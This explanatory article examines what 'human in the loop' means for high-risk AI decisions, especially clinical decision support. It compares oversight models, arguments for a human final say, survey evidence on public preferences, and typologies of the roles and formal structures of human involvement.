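# The human in the loop as final arbiter of AI decisions: who the human is and who should be in control

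## What "human in the loop" means

A human in the loop is a person who has to act before the output of an automated system takes effect. In health care this is usually a doctor. Suppose that software on a hospital ward analyzes a patient's blood results and vital signs and recommends antibiotics for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor on duty has examined the patient and doubts the diagnosis. The antibiotics won't be given unless she accepts the recommendation. If she rejects it and orders something else, she overrides the software, meaning that her decision replaces its output. The final arbiter is the party whose decision stands when the doctor and the software disagree. That appears to be the doctor here, though it remains open whether she has the final say, since the patient may refuse whatever she orders, and the hospital chose the software and wrote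 the rule that she must sign.

Lawmakers and ethics bodies commonly hold that a human must have the final say over decisions made with high-risk systems, those whose errors can seriously harm health, safety or rights. (In EU law, "high-risk" is also a defined legal class.) But people use "human in the loop" for several different arrangements, and in some of them the human decides nothing.

### From feedback control to the clinic

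The loop in the phrase is a feedback loop, a term from control engineering. A controller measures what a process is doing, compares the measurement with a target, corrects the difference and measures again. A thermostat does this without help, but a helmsman who watches the compass and turns the wheel is part of the loop, since the ship drifts off course if he stops. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) traces current thinking back to the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. Norbert Wiener, one of its founders, saw that people who work with machines need to be able to observe what the machine does and act on what they see. Decision support systems followed in the 1960s and 1970s, designed to assist the business managers and military commanders in charge. In the 1990s, machine learning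 researchers gave the human a different job in active learning, a technique in which a program selects the cases that are hardest for it and learns from an expert's labels.

All these uses are still current. IEEE's *Human In The Loop*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body, covers the concept in control systems, simulation, machine learning and decision support. According to *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the people involved may give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions. Only those who make the final decisions are arbiters.

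Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, think the label "human in the loop" is often wrong. They compare two systems. The first recommends videos, and people correct its unsuitable suggestions, but the program uses those corrections to decide by itself what to show. The second assists a physician who has prescribed steroid tablets to a diabetic patient for pain from a knee injury. The software points out the diabetes and suggests that she reconsider. She may keep the prescription because the pain is acute and relief comes first, or change it because she had not known about the diabetes. People and programs exchange information in both systems, but the program has the authority to decide in the first and the physician has it in the second. Natarajan and colleagues would keep "human in the loop" for the video system and call the physician's an "AI-in-the-loop"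 system. The two also need different tests, because accuracy scores are informative about a program that decides alone, while a program that advises a physician should be judged by what happens to her patients.

Regulators and medical ethicists have not adopted this usage. They mostly use "human in the loop" to mean someone in the physician's position, with the power to stop an output before it reaches the patient. Natarajan and colleagues' test is still worth applying wherever the phrase appears, because a person can work in a system all day without having any authority over what it does.

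### Three models of oversight

An expert group set up by the European Commission made the best-known attempt to sort these arrangements in its 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The first of the seven requirements in the guidelines, human agency and oversight, includes three approaches: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the policy paper in which the Commission endorsed the requirements, defines all three in a footnote.

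A human in the loop intervenes in every decision cycle of the system, like the doctor who must accept or reject each sepsis recommendation. The Commission adds that such intervention is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". For example, an automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose every few minutes, day and night. Nobody could approve each adjustment, and waiting for approval would remove most of the benefit of automating the pump.

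The insulin pump therefore suits a human on the loop, who is usually the patient. The Commission defines a person on the loop as someone who can intervene while engineers design the system and who monitors it once it runs. Most writers leave out the design stage and use the term for a system that acts by itself while somebody watches and can step in. According to Lazaros and colleagues, a system with a human on the loop can proceed without the person, unlike one with a human in the loop.

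A human in command is a person or body that oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. A hospital board that buys the sepsis software for intensive care but keeps it off the children's ward is in command in this sense, although its members never see a recommendation about a particular patient.

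In the footnote, the Commission mentions the ability to override the system's decision under "in command" but not in the definition of "in the loop". Taken literally, being in the loop means intervening each time, without necessarily prevailing. Most people who call for a human in the loop assume that the human has the final say.

The same person can also occupy more than one of these positions. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) gives an example from surgical robotics. With a robot that has no autonomy, the surgeon steers every movement. With a more autonomous robot, she is in the loop when she chooses among strategies the robot has generated, and on the loop when she monitors how it carries out the one she chose.

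The guidelines created no legal obligations, and the expert group wanted the degree of oversight to vary. The European Commission observes that an unsuitable book recommendation does far less damage than a misdiagnosed cancer, and so needs less supervision. The less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The EU AI Act has since made human oversight of high-risk systems a legal requirement, with separate duties for providers, which develop or market a system, and deployers, such as hospitals, which use it.

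None of the three models guarantees that the human has any real influence. This worry led to the standard of meaningful human control, which was first debated for autonomous weapons and requires more than the formal presence of a person. As Hille and colleagues summarise their reasoning, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that we can know someone is in the loop and still know little about how much control she exercises, or what options and information she has. She may contribute to the outcome but lack the psychological capacity to understand what the system is doing and respond to it. Even if her actions do affect the result, she may not have the control that moral or legal responsibility requires. The standard is attractive for medicine, where a hurried doctor can approve a recommendation without weighing it, but it remains underdeveloped there. Hille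 and colleagues found 42 health-related publications that used the term, and 28 of them gave it no more than two paragraphs.

### Three kinds of decision support

Apart from the person's position, systems differ in how much of the decision the software leaves to that person.

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a diagnosis, a prediction or a treatment recommendation for a particular patient. Such systems date back to the 1980s, according to *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* by the bioethicists Sabine Salloch and Andreas Eriksen (2024). Recent ones use machine learning to find patterns in data instead of following rules written by people. Radiology, pathology and ophthalmology produce many images, so they adopted these newer systems early. A widely shared definition, which Salloch and Eriksen quote, says that decision support is meant to inform patients as well as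 clinicians, but most of the debate has assumed that the user is a doctor.

Salloch and Eriksen adopt a division into three kinds from the ethicist Matthias Braun and colleagues. The sepsis case can illustrate each.

A conventional system receives patient data and returns a statement for the clinician to consider. For example, a doctor enters blood results and a temperature, and the software reports that sepsis is likely and suggests an antibiotic. The doctor keeps authority over the decision because she chose which facts to enter, can compare the answer with her own examination, and must act before the answer has any effect.

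An integrative system requests and gathers data by itself, presents its result to the clinician and writes that result into the patient's electronic health record. On a ward, for example, the software would pull vital signs from the monitors, request a missing blood value and enter a sepsis risk in the record. The doctor still chooses the treatment, but she relies on facts the software has selected, and its result may be in the record before she has formed a view. A colleague on the next shift may well read it as an established finding. The doctor keeps her formal authority, but the software now does some of the work that used to support it.

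A fully automated system shifts authority from the clinician to the software. The software evaluates the patient's condition, makes a decision and updates the record. To that extent it replaces the clinician's reasoning, whereas the other two kinds of system supplement it. In the sepsis case, it would order the antibiotic. If the order takes effect without anyone reviewing the individual case, the system is autonomous and the doctor is at most on the loop. How far medicine should go in this direction is disputed. Salloch and Eriksen discuss some writers who would let machines take over certain tasks, such as providing an additional diagnosis, and others who hold that developers should only aim to support physicians.

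The division is based on what a system is designed to do, but even a system designed only to advise can gain influence over decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a paper from September 2026, contrasts decision support with "effective decision influence". A recommendation that is advisory on paper can in effect decide the matter if clinicians routinely defer to it, if it determines who gets access to a treatment, or if the institution makes it hard to depart from. This may be partly due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or one's own better judgement. Identifying the final arbiter therefore requires looking at how a system is used as well as how it is designed. A conventional system in a ward where nobody ever disagrees with it may leave the doctor with less real authority than an integrative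 system whose results her colleagues regularly challenge.

### Two open problems

Salloch and Eriksen start from what they call a legal slogan, that there must always be a human in the loop when decisions affect important interests. They find it intuitively plausible to make a human the final arbiter, especially for high-risk uses in health care, but they raise two difficulties that the slogan does not address.

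One concerns what the human contributes. They write that the "human factor" remains "thoroughly vague", especially since machines have outperformed physicians in certain isolated clinical tasks. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 82 studies, which found deep learning models and health professionals about equally good at reading medical images. If the sepsis software recognises the condition as reliably as the doctor does, her signature cannot be required merely because she knows better. She may be there to notice something the software never measured, to answer for the outcome, or because the patient wants to deal with a person. Each of these purposes requires her to act differently, and a rule that requires only her presence leaves her to guess which one applies.

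The other difficulty is that "it is unclear which humans need to be in control," as Salloch and Eriksen write. In the review they cite, by Hille and colleagues, clinicians come up most often and patients sometimes, with an emphasis on informed consent. Salloch and Eriksen wonder whether patients should be co-reasoners who help test and interpret an output, rather than only consenting to it or stating their preferences.

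The legal scholar Nicholson Price (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, distinguishes what the human in the loop is supposed to do from who fills the role, much as Salloch and Eriksen do. On the second question, Price is concerned that designers and regulators imagine a well-trained physician with time to spare, while the actual person may have neither the time nor the training to catch an error. He adds that AI may be most valuable where experts are scarcest. His example is IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic damage to the retina and aims to make widely available a diagnosis that used to require an ophthalmologist. A hospital can narrow the gap between the imagined physician and the actual person by hiring and training people, but that doesn't settle whether the doctor or the patient ought to have the last word, which is what Salloch and Eriksen ask.

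Who the human is and what they should check are easy to confuse, and a rule can settle one question without answering the other. "A doctor must approve every recommendation" specifies the person but not what she should look for. "Someone must check the recommendation against the patient's own account of the symptoms" describes a task that a doctor, a nurse or the patient could carry out. The answers still constrain each other. If the task is to spot a misread scan, the human should probably be a radiologist. If it is to judge whether a treatment's side effects are worth bearing, the patient has a strong claim to the role, and the radiologist has hardly any.

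## Why high-risk decisions are thought to need a human final say

Four arguments support giving a human the last word on a high-risk decision. One is that a person may catch an error the software cannot detect, and another is that somebody has to answer for what happens. Many writers add that people whose lives a decision changes deserve a judgement from someone who can hear reasons and give them, and that the best choice often depends on aims that software cannot settle. These arguments rest on different premises, though defenders of a human final say tend to run them together. A doctor's signature on the sepsis recommendation could satisfy one of them but not the others.

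### Catching errors

The argument from error is that a person can spot and stop software failures that don't show in the output, because someone close to the case often has information the software lacks. This justifies giving that person the final say only if they remove more errors than they introduce.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) retells a case that makes the need for a human final say look obvious. An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one person investigated the result.

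In medicine, people often worry that software that did well in one place will do worse in another. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a single-centre trial in which AI assistance cut the share of stomach tumours and precancerous growths that doctors missed from 27.3% to 6.1%. A later trial with 29,514 participants in 24 hospitals found no significant improvement in detection (1.42% with AI, 1.25% without). These results show why a hospital can't assume that published results will hold on its own wards. Both trials tested doctors working with software, so they don't measure how often a person corrects the software when it fails.

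Huq objects that human reviewers also make mistakes, and that Taylor's case draws attention away from those mistakes. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate. He thinks restricting review to people who have lost out doesn't solve the problem, because people whom the system refused correctly (he calls them "Elizabeth Taylors") will appeal along with the wrongly refused, and the reviewer has no easy way of telling them apart. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Wrong reversals also harm other people, such as the needier applicant who would have received the benefit. If the software lacks a relevant fact, Huq would rather add that fact for everyone than leave reviewers to correct cases one by one.

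This objection is strong where developers can foresee which facts matter, but weaker where the failure is specific to one case. A nurse may realise that the blood sample came from the patient in the next bed, which the software could not have learned from retraining. Huq himself accepts that reviewing individual cases, alongside audits, could help to reveal faults in a system. The argument from error therefore supports a human final say only for tasks and reviewers where review improves the results overall, which has to be measured.

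### Answering for the decision

The argument from answerability doesn't depend on the human being more accurate. Its premises are that somebody must be able to justify a grave decision and take the blame if the justification is bad, that software can do neither, and that nobody can fairly answer for a decision she had no power to change. It follows that a person with that power should have the final say. (How the law distributes liability is a separate question.)

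In *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, Salloch and Eriksen write that clinicians must vouch, implicitly or explicitly, for the tools they use, and so for the trade-offs built into them. For example, developers can set sepsis software to miss very few cases, even though this causes many false alarms. A doctor who follows the software is answerable for giving some patients antibiotics they did not need.

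A person can sign a decision without being able to justify it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for software to read the hearing transcript and documents in disputes over unemployment benefits and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee who agrees signs and issues the decision. A referee who disagrees revises it, and the state's employment department investigates the discrepancy. The aim was to shorten the process from three hours to five minutes. Disagreeing is more trouble than agreeing, and a claimant who asks for the referee's reasons may get reasons that the referee never worked out.

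A defender of the argument can reply that the Nevada plan doesn't meet the argument's own standard. If the referee is there to answer for the ruling, she needs enough time to form a view and enough freedom to reject the draft. That reply is sound, but it means that meeting the requirement takes much more work than getting a signature.

A further question is why the answerable person should act on each case. Huq points out that people choose the data, design and performance targets of every machine-learning system, so there is always a human behind the output. Those people can answer for how the system performs in general, but they can't explain why a doctor should have followed it for a patient with, say, a known allergy to the recommended drug. Huq accepts that a right to a human decision means something distinct only if it requires human judgement after the machine has classified a particular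 person, but he doubts that this timing matters enough to justify a right.

### Hearing the person affected

According to the argument from respect, a person subject to a grave decision is entitled to offer reasons and to receive them. Listening to a reason requires being willing to change one's mind because of it, even if nobody anticipated it. If software can't do this, the person is owed a human judge, even if the hearing would not have changed the outcome.

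Huq tests several versions of this argument and rejects all of them. He thinks "dignity" is too vague to support much without a fuller theory, and he doubts that human decision makers respect it better anyway. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, an official may rank people within minutes, air their failings in front of strangers and come to dislike some of them. An impersonal machine might be less humiliating. He adds that a defendant without legal training may find the court as baffling as any algorithm. Where the law has fixed in advance which facts count, a new reason can't affect the outcome, whoever hears it. He suspects that the rest of the demand for a human might be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* agrees with him and calls for better decisions whether people or machines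 make them.

*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) criticises the common inference that machines are superior because human decision makers are flawed. It argues that this inference leaves out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) defends an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to the general regulation of systems that Huq's approach favours. Some legal theorists also hold that the state has a moral claim to a citizen's allegiance only if she can take part as an equal in decisions about her. Huq finds this unpersuasive, but admits in a footnote that he may not have a complete response.

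His article concerns the state's decisions on matters such as benefits and bail, and not all of it applies to medicine. The point about fixed rules hardly applies, because what a patient says about her symptoms is evidence and nobody can list beforehand which remarks will matter. The point about humiliation does apply, since a patient who is embarrassed about her drinking may well prefer a questionnaire on a screen to a doctor's questions. This suggests that the patient can claim or give up a human hearing as she likes. A rule that a doctor must always decide goes further than respect for the patient requires.

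### Settling the aims

The argument from values begins with the observation that choosing a treatment means ranking outcomes. Suppose two patients have equally worn hip joints. One wants to walk in the mountains again and will accept the risks of an operation. The other fears the anaesthetic more than the pain. Data can show how often the operation succeeds and how often it causes harm, but not how much each patient should care about mobility, pain and risk. Software that recommends surgery to both has a ranking built in, and somebody entitled to set that ranking should be able to reject the recommendation. Bioethicists use the term "computer paternalism" when they debate the danger that software will impose aims on patients.

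Members of the public have made the same point unprompted. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, quote a workshop participant in Germany who said that even if a computer recommends a new hip, the decision depends on how much the individual is suffering. Another participant in Germany disagreed about medicine in general, saying that technology that helps is welcome in hospitals because nearly everyone wants to save lives and keep people healthy, whereas people can't agree on how much power the police should have.

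The second participant has identified the main limit of the values argument, which is that a human has little to settle when the aims are not in dispute. Almost every patient with sepsis wants to survive, so the argument gives a doctor hardly any reason to delay antibiotics. It matters much more for hip surgery or a decision to stop cancer treatment.

A more ambitious objection is that software could ask the patient what she values and work out the best option from her answers. Some writers whom Salloch and Eriksen discuss expect machines to eventually replace human ethical decision-making in certain settings. But such software would still be working from the patient's aims, and she would have to be able to say when it had got them wrong. Many people also find out what they care about only when they face a definite choice. The objection is therefore a reason to replace the doctor's guesses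 about the patient's values, but not to take away the patient's final say.

### The rival view: proven accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 against the demand that medical AI be explainable, which often accompanies the demand for human control. He held that in medicine a system's proven accuracy can matter more than anyone's ability to explain it.

London grants that explanation is a mark of expertise in some fields. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers understand the relevant causes almost completely. Doctors rarely understand causes that well. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on explanatory theories have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing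 as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. London concludes that careful testing is a better reason for trust than a plausible explanation. If a hospital prefers a less accurate decision maker, whether a simpler program or a person, its patients will have more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

He wants regulators to confine each system, however accurate, to the specific task on which testing has shown it to be reliable. He also wants hospitals to compare it with standard care in prospective trials and keep auditing it afterwards. People would still be in control, but mostly of where and for what a system may be used, and much less of individual cases.

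Some replies focus on explanation. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer London's charge that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice". They point out that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. This matters to designers because an accurate system doesn't help anyone if doctors won't use it. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against unexplainable systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. On this view, an opaque system could be acceptable if a doctor can refuse its output.

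The reply that matters most for the final say is that accuracy doesn't settle whose values count. Suppose a test examines 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. At one setting it misses 20 of the sick and raises 20 false alarms. At another it misses 5 and raises 35 false alarms. Both settings produce 40 errors, so both are 96% accurate. Choosing between them requires someone to judge how bad a missed disease is compared with a needless scare and further tests, which a trial can't determine.

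London discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than its rivals but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. It did so because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Critics took this as proof that doctors need to understand how such models work. London replies that the prediction was correct about who dies under standard practice, and would mislead only someone who used it to decide who needs intensive care. That seems right, but someone still has to decide which of these questions the hospital wants answered. Huq, who is as favorable to machine decisions as London, makes a similar concession about fairness. Studies of bail software show that the most common measures of false positives can't all be equal across groups at once, and he treats the choice among them as a matter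 of equity that accuracy can't resolve.

London's argument therefore weakens the argument from error most and leaves the argument from values unaffected. If a system has proved more reliable than the available doctors at a narrow task, giving those doctors a veto on grounds of accuracy may lead to more deaths. London's argument also weakens any version of answerability that requires doctors to explain how the software works, since they can't explain how lithium works either. They can still justify relying on a well-tested tool.

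### Which human each argument supports

If the purpose is to catch errors, the final say should go to an expert, meaning someone who can recognise the kind of failure the software is prone to. Seniority matters only as a sign of that skill. In the sepsis case, the expert could be an infectious disease specialist, or the nurse who has watched the patient since morning and knows that she looked just as flushed before she fell ill.

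The person who answers for a decision should have had authority over it. The consultant in charge of a ward can be the right person to justify a patient's sepsis treatment to the family or an inquiry, even if a colleague knows more about sepsis, because she had the power to order something else. A brilliant trainee without that power can give good advice, but it would be unfair to blame her for the treatment.

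To show respect, the decision maker has to face the patient, or at least be able to hear what the patient says. A radiologist who reads scans in another city may be the best person to catch an error but have no way to hear the patient. A junior doctor at the bedside can hear the patient, though she may have to call the consultant before acting on what she learns.

According to the argument from values, the final say belongs to whoever is entitled to set the aims. For a hip operation, that is the patient. When a choice affects other people, the public also has a claim. For example, hospitals hold some antibiotics in reserve to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, and neither a patient nor her doctor can fairly decide alone how much risk she should bear for the sake of future patients.

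A family doctor who knows her patient well may have the expertise, hold the authority and listen to the patient herself, which may explain why asking for "a human" to decide has so often seemed specific enough. In a large hospital, different people fill these roles, and they can disagree.

### What patients and the public say they want

Public wishes bear on what the law should require, though they don't prove that any of these arguments is sound. Shany (2023) examines the justifications for a human right to a human decision, and counts broad political support, along with moral claims and an analysis of the problem, among the grounds on which lawmakers have recognised new human rights.

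The largest study here, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), put the same questions to 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and to 1,488 in mid-2023, after it. Both samples were weighted to represent the Swiss population. Respondents considered seven decisions, including making a diagnosis, stopping a therapy, granting a loan and releasing a prisoner. For each, they chose one of four options: AI decides alone, AI decides and a human always checks the decision, a human decides with AI advice, or only humans decide.

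Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of respondents who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% in the first survey to 26% in the second, while support for AI alone was 8% and then 7%. About nine in ten respondents, on average, chose one of the three options in which a human makes or checks the decision, both before and after ChatGPT. Resistance to AI acting alone was greatest where the stakes were high, and only about 3% would accept AI stopping a patient's therapy without human oversight. Women were more sceptical than men of AI's role in the two medical decisions, and the gap had widened by 2023.

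These results count against the prediction in The Regulatory Review that the preference for human decisions may fade, at least over those 18 months. But they are three years old, and fewer than half of the second sample had ever tried ChatGPT. More basically, they don't show which human people want in control, because the answer options mention "a human" without indicating whether this is a doctor, an official or the patient.

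Woodruff and colleagues, researchers from Google and the research firm Ipsos, explored people's reasons further in five three-hour workshops in late 2019, with 60 participants in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The groups discussed stroke diagnosis, job applications, credit scores and law enforcement. Participants expected AI to be good at mechanical tasks and poor at moral judgement. Some feared being among the 5% of people a 95% accurate system gets wrong, with nobody to turn to. They valued what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability, the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. Of the four arguments, those about being heard and about values mattered to them at least as much as the one about errors.

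Not all the participants wanted a human to decide if a system would be more accurate. One German participant said that if doctors got 25% of diagnoses wrong, they would prefer a system that was right 85% of the time, and worried mainly that medical knowledge would be lost. Woodruff and colleagues also cite British citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence for several days before giving a view. The jurors put accuracy above explanation in health care, but not in the other situations they considered. London's ranking therefore has some public support in the field he wrote about, although people who don't need an explanation may still want a doctor to decide.

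Insisting on human judgement can lead to worse results, as Huq shows with a case from Flint, Michigan. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city replaced a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes with human decisions, and the hit rate fell sharply.

The people with most to fear from a bad AI system may look to regulators for protection, rather than to the person who approves its decisions. For *Cautious optimism* (2025), Townsend, Hodge and colleagues collected interviews and long questionnaires from 20 people in the United Kingdom in late 2024. They chose participants for diversity, and 17 of the 20 placed themselves in at least one minority or marginalised group, so the results don't represent the British public. Participants were hopeful about medical AI but worried about losing autonomy, about bias and about worse care. The researchers gave the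 example of a triage system for emergency departments whose findings a practitioner approves, amends or rejects. Participants still placed responsibility for preventing such harms mainly with regulators.

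## What the human in the loop is supposed to do

Salloch and Eriksen call the human factor "thoroughly vague", a description that covers several problems. Suppose a hospital requires a human to review every recommendation from its sepsis software before it takes effect. This rule can be unclear to the staff in three ways, and each needs a different fix.

"Review" is a vague term with borderline cases. A doctor who spends ten minutes with the chart has reviewed the AI's recommendation, and one who clicks "accept" while talking to another patient has not. A doctor who reads the recommendation and clicks two seconds later is somewhere in between, and no further fact about those two seconds would settle whether she exercised control. The hospital can draw a line, for example by locking the "accept" button until she has opened the blood results. Any such line will be a little arbitrary, but the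 staff will know where it is.

"Review" is also ambiguous. It could mean checking the recommendation for mistakes, judging whether this patient would want the treatment, or taking responsibility for it. A doctor can do one of these thoroughly and leave the others undone, so telling her to review for longer doesn't help. BMJ Future Health (2026) asks who appraises the systems, who interprets an output for the individual patient and who ensures safe use. These could easily be three different people, but it notes that American, European and World Health Organization bodies all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. "Loop" is ambiguous too, as *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) shows with the example of an elevator. If the elevator's task is to travel to a requested floor, nobody has been in the loop since elevator operators disappeared, but if the task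 includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop.

Finally, the order is underspecified. The meaning of "human" is clear, but the order doesn't specify which human, so the consultant, a pharmacist or the patient herself would satisfy it. Adding a name or job title would fix this. Crootof and colleagues expressly leave aside who the human should be and how to train them, and focus on the ambiguity.

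### Nine roles

The three law professors disagree about whether machines or people make better decisions, and they take no side in their article. They define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. The definition doesn't require the person to be effective, because lawmakers often put people into automated processes without making sure they can do anything there. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a rule-maker might want a person in the loop. The table applies these reasons to the doctor on the sepsis ward.

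| Role | What the doctor is there to do | Does she need the power to override? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Notice that the software is wrong about this patient | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over when the software breaks down | Yes |
| Justificatory | Explain to the patient why she is getting antibiotics | No, but she needs insight into the software's reasons |
| Dignitary | Treat the patient as a person and hear her out | Only if the hearing can change the outcome |
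| Accountability | Answer for the treatment | Yes, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Show that the hospital has done something about the risks of AI | No |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No, a delay is enough |
| Warm body | Keep her job | No |
| Interface | Put the patient's complaints into terms the software accepts, and pass on the result | No |

Crootof and colleagues give the answers in the last column for correcting errors, giving reasons and absorbing blame. The other answers follow from each role's purpose. Five of the nine roles don't need a final arbiter, so a hospital could comply with a rule written for one of those five while the software decides every case.

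The corrective role has three parts, the simplest of which is catching plain mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud, send questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked, and seize their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply, all without a person taking part. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of review, since the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, and 44% is still a high error rate. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

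Situational correction means adjusting an output that is right in general but wrong for the case at hand. For example, software may estimate the risk of an operation on the assumption that the surgeon can give a blood transfusion if necessary. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions should adjust the estimate. Bias correction means counteracting a system that treats some groups worse than others, such as facial recognition that misidentifies Black women more often than white men. This is difficult for someone who reviews one case at a time, because each unfair result may look reasonable on its own and the pattern appears only across many cases.

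An organisation can also use accountability cynically, by keeping a person in the loop to take the blame for failures she couldn't have prevented. M.C. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, because she protects the technology, and the people who built and bought it, as the front of a car absorbs a crash to protect the driver.

Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins. Abulibdeh and colleagues reach a similar view about health care in *Who's really in the loop?* (Lancet, 2026). They describe human oversight as more symbolic reassurance than real protection, partly because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning an output properly.

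One person can fill several roles at once, but the roles may conflict. In criminal sentencing, for example, a judge may be there both to correct errors and to protect defendants' dignity. If software predicted reoffending more accurately than any judge (Crootof and colleagues consider this an immense "if"), anyone who wants judges there to correct errors should stop them from departing from the prediction, since their departures would add more errors than they removed. Those who care more about dignity might keep the judge in charge and accept the extra errors. If the law says only that a judge must decide, the two groups will disagree about whether it is working.

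People also present one role for the human as another. Professionals whose jobs are at risk have an incentive to say that they are needed to catch errors, and sometimes they are right. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which stresses that AI should assist doctors, not replace them. Regulators could also reduce errors by demanding more accurate software, but they are less likely to consider this if nobody mentions that the human's role is partly to protect jobs. Crootof and colleagues say lawmakers should state the role openly, or at least require the companies that build and use the systems to do so.

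### The MABA-MABA trap

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better in air traffic control. Engineers came to call such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The items are often true. Software is fast and consistent and doesn't get bored, while people cope better with unfamiliar situations. Lawmakers infer from this that adding a person to a machine will produce a system with the strengths of both, an inference Crootof and colleagues call the "MABA-MABA trap".

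This goes wrong because combining people and machines creates tasks that were on neither list. Somebody has to watch a machine that is nearly always right, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events. They also lose skills they no longer practise. And control has to pass between person and machine, often at the worst moment. A self-driving car may follow a motorway well but fail to recognise debris on the road. People handle the unexpected better than cars, but they need more than a second to do it, and American investigators found 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had switched itself off less than a second before impact. Courts tend to blame whoever was driving, so the threat of lawsuits may even encourage manufacturers to hand over control this late, in which case the accountability role makes the corrective role impossible.

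Handing more control to people doesn't avoid the problem either. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain had put it into manual mode. He didn't know that this removed some safeguards and allowed steering to pass from one station to another by accident. The display showed which station had control, but the print was so small that neither helmsman noticed. The navy blamed the captain and later bought a modified version of the same system for its other destroyers.

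For some years, teams of a person and a chess program beat both people and programs playing alone. Crootof and colleagues accept that such combinations can work, and object only to the assumption that they do so automatically. They recommend regulating the whole system, including the software, its users and how they interact. American railway rules already do this for automatic train control. Designers must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, warn her early enough to act, and tell her what the system has done and why. They may use no more than seven colours on a display. An order that "a human must review" the output of sepsis software is much less specific. Price has since applied the criticism to medicine, arguing, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), that current oversight relies too heavily on individual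 clinicians.

### How much a person's answer can change

The nine roles are purposes, and a rule-maker who has chosen one still needs an arrangement that lets the person fulfil it. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort arrangements by how far a person's answers can affect the result. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to something outside itself and continue with the answer. In their version, a person answers the questions. She needn't be right or even consistent, and she counts as an oracle only because the programmers can't write down her answers in advance.

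The human's answers matter only if the program asks at least one "real query", a question to which different answers can lead to different results. A program that ignores the replies asks no real queries, however many questions it asks.

In trivial monitoring, the program turns the patient's data, *x*, into a result, *t(x)*, and the person can only let it through or stop it, so there is no real query. A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject works this way.

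In an endpoint action, the program makes exactly one real query to the person, and her answer is the result. The program turns the input *x* into something for her to consider, *t(x)*, and the result is *f(t(x))*, where *f* is her judgement. (Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.) The route planner now offers the fastest route, the one that uses the least fuel and the one with the most filling stations, and the driver chooses. Lazaros and colleagues describe a medical example in which a system reads prostate scans and gives its assessment to a radiologist, who can confirm, modify or reject it.

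Involved interaction (a Turing reduction) has more than one real query, and the number isn't fixed beforehand. The program asks a question, *t₁(x)*, receives an answer, *a*, uses it to form the next question, *t₂(x, a)*, and so on. For example, the driver tells the planner that she wants to visit her sister. The planner asks when she is leaving, what she needs to bring and who is coming along, and may end by suggesting the train.

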